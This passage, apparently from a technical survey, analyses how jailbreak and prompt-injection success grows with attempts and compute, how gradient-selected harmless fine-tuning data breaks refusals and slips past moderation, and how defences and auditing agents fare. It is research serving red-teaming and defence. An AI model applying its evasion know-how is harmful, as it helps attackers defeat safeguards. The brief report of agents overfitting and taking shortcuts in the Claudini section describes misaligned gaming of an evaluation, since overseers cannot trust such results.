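Estimating p for each request and applying the formula separately accounts for differences between requests, but this method underestimated success when Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used the results of 100 tries to predict success after 1,000, and the predictions were off by 12.04 points on average, nearly always too low. If a request fails 100 times, its estimated p is zero, so the formula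 predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a 0.3% chance per try has a 74% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

Their solution was to estimate how p varies across the whole set. They assumed that the values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N this gives

share of requests still unbroken ≈ C · N^(−α)

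where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken. A success rate of 60% after 100 tries would then become 84% after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.66 points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge.

Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a specially trained model to write its strings did better than random alterations on the first try. By the fifteenth try, the random alterations had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. With enough tries, an attack that works occasionally on most requests overtakes one that works often on only a few. Ranking attacks by one try per request can therefore underrate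 the one a persistent opponent would choose.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In tests on small open models with up to 10,000 variations per request, the exponent in the formula for unbroken requests rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many tries removes only a fifth of the remaining requests, whereas with an exponent of 2 it removes 99% of them. A fixed exponent fitted to a small test would therefore make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who makes many attempts. The earlier results are also consistent with a rising exponent. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates, and Feng and colleagues' were slightly too low in nine of their twelve tests.

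Biroli replaced the beta distribution with one that gives fewer requests an extremely small chance of success. On two Qwen models, it predicted the share of requests unbroken after 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that success eventually starts to grow exponentially. Because a test set is finite, only its hardest request is left after enough tries, and the curve then follows the simple formula for that one request. The change came sooner in smaller random subsets of the requests, as it should if this explanation is right.

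Most earlier studies tried each variation only once. Biroli collected up to 300 replies to each variation, which separates the effect of the wording from random differences between replies. Suppose half of the variations of a request have a 10% chance of success and half have none. Twenty replies to one random variation then have a 44% chance of including at least one success, compared with 64% for one reply to each of twenty random variations. The same calculation applies to requests with unequal chances of success. The difference nearly disappears when all the chances are very small.

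A related problem is that repeated tries may not differ. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, 100 tries are equivalent to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of tries. In its main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

These curves depend on the judge as well as the model. On the same replies, one of Biroli's automatic judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample from one model without knowing the verdicts, only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. The exponent rose with either judge, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its height. With the stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests failed in all 10,000 tries.

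### What developers report

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat describes such figures from the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an attacker tried to inject instructions.

| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
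|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 17.8% | not given by VentureBeat |
| Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If every case had a 17.8% chance per attempt, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took 200 attempts, so some cases must have been much harder than others, or the later attempts must have been too similar to the earlier ones to add much. The safeguards lowered the final success rate by 21.5 points, but the attacker still succeeded in more than half of the cases.

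In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even with no safeguards in place. This is strong evidence that the setting matters, but it can't show that the risk is zero. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 1.5% per attempt would still produce 200 straight failures about 5% of the time.

Later Claude models have done better on some tests of prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found, partly from a new benchmark, that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6. Each comparison is between models that took the same test,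 but none measures how much safer the newer models are than Opus 4.6 was at the attacker's 200th attempt. That would require the same tasks, attacker and number of tries.

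## How success grows with iterations and computing power

A search builds on its earlier progress, so its success rate can grow faster than that of resampling, where each try is independent. But the success rate can also stop growing if the search gets stuck.

### Reading the curve

Success rates usually rise quickly with more iterations and then flatten, as they did in the attack on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The easiest cases succeed early in a search, when many changes help. After that, helpful changes are rare and most of the remaining cases are difficult.

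In one attack on image-reading models, success followed the usual pattern of rising with more iterations and then levelling off. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate across six commercial models of 69.5% after 100 iterations and 85.5% after 300. The rate then fell to 82.5% after 400 and was 84.5% after 500. The attack optimises images on other models and then uses them against closed ones, so the later iterations may have exploited details that the closed models don't share.

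A search can keep lowering its loss while its success rate stays flat. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence meant to lead searches into misleading local minima, and tests it with longer attacks. The average loss was 1.190 after 1,000 iterations, 1.070 after 2,000 and 0.952 after 4,000, while the success rate stayed at 0%. *Snare* concludes that extra iterations only use more of the attacker's computing power. But the loss fell by about 0.12 with each doubling, so the search had slowed but not stopped. At that pace, halving the final loss would take four more doublings, to 64,000 iterations. The test doesn't show whether the attack would work by then, or whether a different search would succeed sooner.

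Stopping a search early can also make difficult requests look impossible. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested 40 open models with a search that spends more effort on requests that resist it. It needed 13.68 rounds on average, each of ten iterations, and the median was in single digits for most models. But the slowest request took 6 rounds on one model and 926 on another. A researcher who stopped every search after 50 rounds would have recorded the slowest requests as safe. (The reported success rate was 100% on every model, but this rests on an automatic scorer similar to the one that guided the search, so some successes may be false.)

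Researchers fit formulas to these curves to predict what a larger budget would achieve. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, used a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

success = A · (1 − e^(−C/c))

Here C is the computing power used, A is the limit on the success rate, however much computing power is used, and c sets how quickly the success rate approaches that limit. If A is 80% and c is 100 units, the attack succeeds 51% of the time after 100 units, 69% after 200 and 76% after 300.

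*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* uses a formula with no such ceiling. If p is the success rate,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log C + b

Each doubling of C multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 2^a. If a is 1, a doubling raises a success rate from 2% to 3.9%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. This curve also flattens, but only because it is approaching 100%. The two formulas can fit the same results but predict very different success rates for larger budgets, so a good fit doesn't show that a plateau is permanent.

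### What an iteration costs

The amount of work in one iteration can vary greatly between attacks. An attack that rewrites a request and reads the reply may need one call to the target model per iteration. A full GCG run scores 512 candidates in each of 500 iterations, which adds up to about a quarter of a million queries, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

To compare such different attacks, researchers often estimate the number of arithmetic operations. Processing L tokens with a model that has N weights takes about

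operations ≈ 2 · N · L

The table applies this estimate to one full GCG run on a model with 7 billion weights, assuming 100 tokens per query. The last two rows are based on an assumed processor that rents for $2 an hour and performs between 10^13 and 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Unit | One full GCG run |
|---|---|
| Iterations | 500 |
| Queries | 256,000 |
| Operations | about 3.6 × 10^17 |
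| Time on one processor | 1 to 10 hours |
| Money | $2 to $20 |

The right unit for measuring an attack's effort depends on what limits the attacker. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* for counting calls to the target model when the attacker has no access to its weights. Every such attack has to call the target, outsiders can count the calls exactly, and a company can limit them or suspend the account. Nobody can interrupt a search on a downloaded model, so time and money matter more there. An inexpensive attack can still be slow. The attacks on Gemini through the fine-tuning service cost less than $10 altogether, but a single case could take 60 hours.

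A study by He and colleagues compared eleven attacks at equal numbers of calls, and the ranking again depended on how many calls were allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N jailbreaking. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. The ranking also depended on the target model. With 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests on GPT-4o and best-of-N on 54.5%, but on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% and TAP on 22.5%.

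Counting only calls to the target leaves out the work the attacker does elsewhere. One attack in the study, which uses a second model to rewrite each request, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average with only 3.9 calls to the target. It needed so few because it used the second model heavily before sending anything to the target. He and colleagues therefore counted calls to the second model separately, and found that no attack of this type was best on both measures.

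*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computing power used in a whole attack by adding up the operations performed by the target, the attacker's model and the judge. Its version of GCG scores 128 candidates per iteration, and the gradient is counted as three more passes through the model. By this formula, one iteration takes roughly 1.8 × 10^14 operations on a 7-billion-weight model, about 50 times as many as the model needs to write a 250-token reply. Attacking 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours of processor time with GCG, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for attacks that used ready-made templates or a second model's rewrites.

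Those GCG runs had at most ten iterations, less than 1% of the operations in a full run. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG never reached a 50% success rate on any model, but this result covers only those first ten iterations.

Counting operations can also understate the computation behind an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that an attacker who looks up a finished jailbreak online would appear to have used no computation. The count also understates the computation behind attacks that start from a prepared prompt or string, because someone else has already done part of the work.

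Attacking a model with GCG takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues compared four types of attack and found that those based on rewriting prompts usually achieved more per computing operation than those based on optimisation. They also found that misinformation was easier to obtain than other harmful content, so an amount of computation that is enough for one kind of request may be too little for another.

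### Larger models and more safety training

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how many TFLOPs (units of 10^12 operations) attacks needed to reach a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

| | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: work to reach 50% success | 20.0 TFLOPs | 399.7 TFLOPs |
| GCG: success within ten iterations | 99% | 73% |
| Templates: work to reach 50% success | 8.2 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs |
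| Templates: success within ten attempts | 99% | 94% |

GCG used 20 times as much computation against the larger model, while the template attack used only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation but hardly at all against those that need little. The success rates support this, but the computation figures make the difference look larger than it is. Each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation, which accounts for much of GCG's increase. For the template attack, most of the computation in their formula comes from a separate judge reading the replies, and the judge was the same size for both targets. An attacker who read the replies personally would not need that computation.

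*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also finds that size alone does not reliably protect a model. The study trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights to classify text, for example to recognise spam, and attacked them with GCG. Larger models were often harder to fool, but on the spam task GCG succeeded more often on a model with 6.7 billion weights than on one with 124 million. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers of iterations at every size, so larger models took more computing power to attack mainly because each iteration used more.

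Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added both the successful and unsuccessful attack texts to its training data. Five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. On the spam task, adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computing power as the model's original training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10% for the same effort.

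The study then compared what each side gained from more computing power. It measured how much work an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender spent more on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

attacker's cost ∝ (defender's training cost)^s

and s was below 1 for every model size. Suppose s is 0.5. If the defender spends four times as much, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep the same success rate. When both sides double their spending, the attacker comes out ahead.

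However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computing power than defending it, although the study did not reach that point. A developer also does the training only once and the protection applies to every input, whereas an attacker must use computing power again for each new text. This favours the developer unless one successful text is enough to do the damage or can be reused.

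These results may also be too favourable to the defender, because the attacks closely resembled those used in training. The training attacks put strings at the end of a text, and no model size reliably kept its protection when the attacker put the string at the beginning.

Further training can make a model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an open model, Tulu3, across the three stages of training that followed its initial training. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after the first of these stages, in which the model learned from example replies, and on 54% after the last. The success rate for templates rose from 50% to 90%. The researchers suggest that the later stages rewarded other qualities at the expense of careful refusals.

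Safety training had mixed effects too. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The extra training lowered the success rate within ten iterations from 98% to 75% for an attack that rewrites requests, but raised it from 36% to 67% for GCG. Against the rewriting attack, the ordinary model was harder to break at small budgets and the safety-trained version at larger ones, so testing only at a small budget would have given the wrong ranking for a persistent attacker.

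### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use computing power when the model answers, by giving a reasoning model longer to write out intermediate steps before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helps two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

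In one set of tests, the model had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with malicious instructions on a web page.

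Longer reasoning helped the model resist even an attacker who had its weights and could optimise embeddings directly. But when the size of the embeddings was not limited, the attack soon succeeded almost every time.

Reasoning for longer did not help the target model resist some harmful requests. An attacker model could often remove the obvious bad intent and ask for information that also has legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a request may not break the rules, even if an automatic judge counts it as a successful attack. More reasoning can't determine what an unclear rule should allow, though it helps a model apply a clear one.

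They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the work for attackers compared with the lowest, but the levels in between hardly differed. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so it could easily be off by a fifth. The table doesn't list how much computing power each level used, so we can't tell how much protection each doubling of computing power adds.

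*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was kept hidden. When the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it works better as an addition to training than as a replacement.

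Whether the attacker or the defender gains more from each doubling of computing power depends on the defence. With adversarial training, the attacker gained more at every model size tested. With longer reasoning, the defender could push the attack success rate close to zero on tasks with clear rules, but gained little when the rules were vague. A company also pays for longer reasoning on harmless requests, although it often improves those answers.

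### Searching for better search methods

All of these comparisons take the attack method as given. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents tried to improve the method. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 published methods with their results. It repeatedly wrote a new version, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next. The agents wrote programs that searched for attack texts, rather than writing the texts themselves. Every program had the same computing budget as the older methods in that test.

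One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages break a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the checker let a harmful request through, though an attacker would still have to get an answer from the model it protects. The researchers optimised the attack on a single request and tested it on 40 new ones.

| | Loss on the training request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
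|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Another older method | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Another older method | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent's first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The older methods fitted the training request almost perfectly but did much worse on new requests. They overfitted, meaning that the search exploited details of the training request that other requests don't share. Of the five methods, the one with the lowest training loss had the lowest success rate. More iterations on the same request could have lowered the training loss further without improving results on other requests.

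The gain from 48% to 80% means the attack worked on 32 of the 40 requests instead of 19. Part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tested about 100 versions in each run and reported the one that did best on those same requests. The older methods had a similar but smaller advantage, since 48% was the best of 33 results. Testing on new requests would have given a fairer estimate for both. But two separate runs reached similar results with quite different programs, so the improvement is unlikely to be all luck.

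The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections. The attacker had to make it print a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best older method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of 50 cases, and the agents' best methods succeeded in all 50. The agents had developed these methods on three unrelated models, where the task was to produce random tokens, so the methods were not tailored to this defence. On an 8-billion-parameter version, the best success rate was 92%.

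The agents made most of their gains by recombining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local minima. They did much worse without the library of earlier work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its lowest training loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods.

Adjusting the settings of older methods achieved less. A standard tuning program ran 100 trials on each of 25 such methods, and training loss kept falling while loss on new targets stopped improving. The best method from Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.26 on new targets, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned method.

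Agents can also overfit or cheat. Late in one run, Claude began exceeding the length limit on the added text and trying many random seeds. This greatly lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the random-token task without improving the search. The shortcut's loss on new targets was only 0.04, but it did worse than the tuned older methods against Meta-SecAlign.

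Developing an attack method can take less computing power than using it. Each trial against the safeguard model had a budget of 10^15 operations, so 100 trials took about 10^17, not counting the agent's own computing. A single attack in the final test could use three times as much as all 100 trials. The attacker also needs to develop the method only once. A budget for each attack therefore leaves out method development, one of the easiest ways for an attacker to become more effective.

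### What a robustness figure can claim

A success rate measures what one method achieved on a particular set of cases with a particular budget. It is a minimum for what attackers could achieve, unless the judge counted failed attacks as successes. The true risk can be well above that minimum. On Meta-SecAlign, a better method raised the success rate from 82% to 100% with the same budget. Even when the success rate clearly levels off as the budget grows, the cause may be the method's limits rather than the model's resistance.

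A more useful test applies several strong methods, continues until new successes have become rare, and reports the whole curve along with the computing power used. The part of the curve that matters depends on how people can access the model. A company that reliably blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests can focus mainly on success within 20 requests, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights should look at the far end of the curve, because it can't stop a search once someone has downloaded the model.

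## Choosing fine-tuning data by a loss or gradient score

Prompt searches don't change the model's weights. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can change them, and a loss or gradient can help choose the training data. A program scores each example in an ordinary dataset by estimating how much training on it would weaken the model's refusals, and the attacker trains on the highest-scoring examples. These examples can look entirely harmless. One that researchers selected this way asked for three planets in the solar system.

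Gradients are useful for choosing fine-tuning data because they show how training on an example would move the weights. Two examples can move the weights in similar directions even if their texts have nothing in common.

Unlike GCG, a selection attack can score each example once and stop. An optimised string works only when someone adds it to a request, but a fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests without one. Labunets and colleagues used a fine-tuning service only to read the loss and ignored the trained model. An attacker with downloaded weights could train on openly harmful data, so harmless-looking data matters most for services that check what customers upload. It also matters to honest developers, who can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training on it.

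### Selected examples compared with random ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used a gradient score to choose 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. They sent the model 520 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-3.5 rated as fully harmful. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, used a different gradient score with the same model and collections. GPT-4 rated the replies to 330 requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Both studies also trained the model on 100 random examples as the random-signal control.

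| Training data | He: Alpaca | He: Dolly | Guan: Alpaca | Guan: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% | 1.38 | 1.61 |

The selected examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which produced 65.8% in the first study and a score of 3.55 in the second. On Alpaca, random data accounted for 13.0 points of the 66.5-point rise, and the gradient score accounted for the rest, about four-fifths. In the Gemini experiment, the loss accounted for only slightly more than half of the gain.

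He et al. also trained the model on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. On Alpaca the success rate was 3.8%, below the rate for random data, as expected if the ranking works. On Dolly it was 17.5%, about twice the rate for random data, although results varied a lot between runs. A simpler version of the score had ranked Dolly almost backwards, with success rates of 4.9% for the top 100 examples and 47.9% for the bottom 100. A score can therefore separate more damaging data from less damaging data but rank them in the wrong order.

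The random control shows that the score helps, but a simple property of the selected examples, such as their topic or length, might explain part of the effect. Training on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset, gave a success rate of 41.0%, three times the rate for random Alpaca data. The first version of Guan and colleagues' score favoured examples with very short answers. Such examples mainly train the opening of a reply, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. A stricter control would use random examples with the same topics, formats and lengths as the selected ones.

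Data chosen using Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged other models, but by less. The selected Alpaca examples led to 43.3% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% for random ones, and to 48.8% on Gemma-7B, compared with 34.2%. The advantage over random data shrank from 53.5 points to 17.4 and 14.6 respectively, partly because random data did more damage to these models.

### When random data also does damage

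*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the gradient score from He and colleagues on newer models, with 1,000 examples instead of 100. The table gives the share of harmful replies on DirectHarm4, a set of openly harmful requests.

| Model and collection | Before training | Random | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 51.3% | 30.0% |
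| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 37.3% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 75.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 72.5% | 46.5% |

On Alpaca, the ranking works as expected, though the advantage over random data is only 2 points on Llama 3.1. On Dolly, even the examples ranked safest did more damage than random ones. The random figures may be too low, however. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same three models on 1,000 random Dolly examples and measured between 50.5% and 55.3% on the same set of requests. Compared with those figures, the examples ranked safest would be about as damaging as random data, or less. The random baseline can therefore differ between studies by as much as the effect it is used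 to measure. Both studies averaged three random samples, so differences in training or scoring probably matter more than which examples were drawn.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for SEAL, a score that uses the loss. Its figures for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples are identical in 16 of 18 comparisons. This looks like a copying error, so we can't tell from these results whether the loss ranks data well. The best score in the study used the model's internal activations. On DirectHarm4, fine-tuning on its highest-ranked examples led to success rates of 45.5% to 91.0%, compared with 0% to 10.2% for its lowest-ranked examples.

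Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, question whether selection matters much. In their tests, random, highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples all broke refusals to a similar degree. Training on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They conclude that examples whose gradients conflict with safety training are sufficient but not necessary to cause the damage.

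They trace the damage to the model's last layers. After fine-tuning, the model still represented the signals that lead to a refusal, but signals for complying had become stronger. Making replies begin with a refusal phrase cut the success rate by 50% without changing the weights, which suggests that much of the earlier safety training remained.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of He and colleagues. If a training run is strong enough to break refusals with any data, choosing the data by score can't help much, just as the loss added little on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The score should matter most when ordinary data does little damage, as it did on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

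### More examples and more training

Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 selected examples and then declined as more were added. The extra examples come from further down the ranking, so they dilute the most damaging ones. Because the test changes the quality of the selection along with its size, it doesn't show the effect of adding equally damaging examples.

Even so, when Guan and colleagues replaced only 1% of 2,000 ordinary examples with selected ones, the model became clearly more harmful than with random data alone. In another test, they trained on the selected examples and then on 2,000 ordinary ones. Much of the damage remained, although it faded faster when the later data was of a different kind and the training changed the weights more quickly.

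Most of the harm can happen in the first pass through the data. In one comparison by He and colleagues, the success rate was 48.8% after one pass through the selected examples and 54.8% after five.

With ordinary data, safety can decline slowly at first. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early on, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4, even though the weights were moving quickly in a harmful direction. The score dropped below 1 later, when the weights were moving more slowly. A developer who tested this model early in training could have missed most of the damage.

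### Why checking each example can miss the effect

Fine-tuning services often screen uploaded data for harmful content. Li and colleagues point out that the usual filters look for clearly harmful text and were not built to find harmless text that weakens refusals. Two common moderation tools flagged far fewer of the examples Guan and colleagues selected than of those in a standard harmful set. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also craft harmful training data to get past moderation.

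A filter can judge every example correctly and still miss their combined effect. Suppose a model stops refusing once training has moved it by 1 unit, and a filter rejects any example that moves it by more than 0.1. A hundred examples that each move it by 0.01 all pass, and together they break the model. (Real effects don't add up this neatly.)

In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that harmful information can lie in a pattern across many exchanges that are each ordinary on their own, so a check that examines one exchange at a time has nothing to detect. They demonstrated this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where their attack passed the data screening and largely evaded a stricter monitor they had built to check the fine-tuned model's replies.

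Fine-tuning data that only weakens refusals makes the attack easier to detect. Davies and colleagues note that the fine-tuned model gives its harmful answers in readable text, so a filter on its replies can still catch them.

### Using the score to remove data

A developer can use the same kind of score to find damaging examples and leave them out. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Gradient* for Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, trained three small models on the rest, and attacked them with GCG.

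| GCG success rate | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Without the 20% a language model rated least safe | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Without the 20% chosen by gradient | 37.0% | 30% | 41% |

Removing data based on its content barely helped, while removing it based on the gradient score lowered the success rate by 7 to 11 points. Using the gradient score also worked better than removing 20% of the data at random, so the benefit did not come just from training on less data. Scoring took about an hour on eight processors. The models mostly kept their other abilities, but GCG still succeeded on at least 30% of requests.

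The random control matters for defences too. On Qwen3-4B, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a success rate of 16.6% with ordinary training, 11.8% with randomly selected data, and 2.7% to 6.0% with data selected by gradient. Random selection alone accounts for about 5 points of the drop.

Even with filtering, fine-tuning often leaves a model much less safe than it was before. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples before training Llama 3.1. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 11.0% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 61.8% without filtering, 52.0% with the gradient score and 32.5% with their own score. Li and colleagues found that on coding, medical and maths data, their filter lowered the attack success rate by at most about 6 percentage points compared with random selection, and in some cases hardly at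 all.

Openly harmful data is much easier to remove. In one test in *GradShield* (2026), filtering cut the success rate from 100% to 7%, close to the original model's 4%. We can infer little from such results about data that looks harmless. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes dropping only the risky tokens within an example. On harmless data, this preserved safety better than removing whole examples, and the model learned its new task better.

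### Adding safety data and limiting the update

A company can also add examples of refusals to a customer's data. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safety examples consistently reduced the harm from their selected data. Adding more examples from one source of safety data helped further, but adding more from another sometimes made the model slightly more harmful, possibly because many of the answers in that source were neutral rather than clear refusals. Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, did not easily prevent the harm.

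*SPARD* (2026) combines safety data with a limit on how training can change the weights. In its tests, safety examples equal to 3% to 10% of the data were enough for strong protection, and the average attack success rate was 9.45%. Those tests used openly harmful training data, so the method may work differently on data selected to look harmless.

Defences that limit how fine-tuning changes the weights can also become less effective. Guo and colleagues tested two training methods that restrict or smooth these changes. Both reduced the early damage from harmless data but protected the model less as the amount of data grew. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which follows 96 attacks for 3,375 training steps each, likewise argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues. A defence that works in a short training run may therefore only delay the damage.

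### Testing the model after training

Testing the fine-tuned model avoids having to predict what the data will do. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) asked an AI agent to rate the risk of eight models fine-tuned by attackers' methods and five fine-tuned for honest purposes. The agent had access to the training data and to each model before and after training.

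| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools, including both models | 56.2% |

Testing with standard requests missed many attacks because some models misbehaved only when a request contained a secret trigger or used a code. An agent that had read the training data could work out what to try.

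The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of honest models with each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate is a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection fell to 6.2% with all tools but was still 45.3% with a smaller set.

False alarms would also be a problem for a large service. If one in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs is malicious, 100,000 jobs include 100 attacks. At the reported rates, the auditor would flag about 56 of them along with about 1,000 honest jobs, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real attacks. Some of the false alarms could still be useful, because honest jobs can weaken a model's refusals too. Egler and colleagues found these cases hard to judge, since the model may be less safe even though the customer did nothing wrong.

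## Withholding the signal, and attacks carried over from other models

A company that runs a model on its own computers decides which numbers its customers can see, including the loss. Attack searches rely heavily on the loss to choose among candidates, so hiding it should hinder attackers considerably. The size of the effect depends on what they can use instead.

### What vendors have hidden

OpenAI has offered token probabilities with its chat models' replies since December 2023, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note, but only for the most likely tokens at each position. This truncation can leave a search without a signal to guide it. If a model is about to refuse, the first word of a compliant answer might be its 500th most likely token. A change that moved the word up to 100th place would be progress, but the attacker would not see it in a list of the top 20.

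Another feature, logit bias, made the truncation less effective. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

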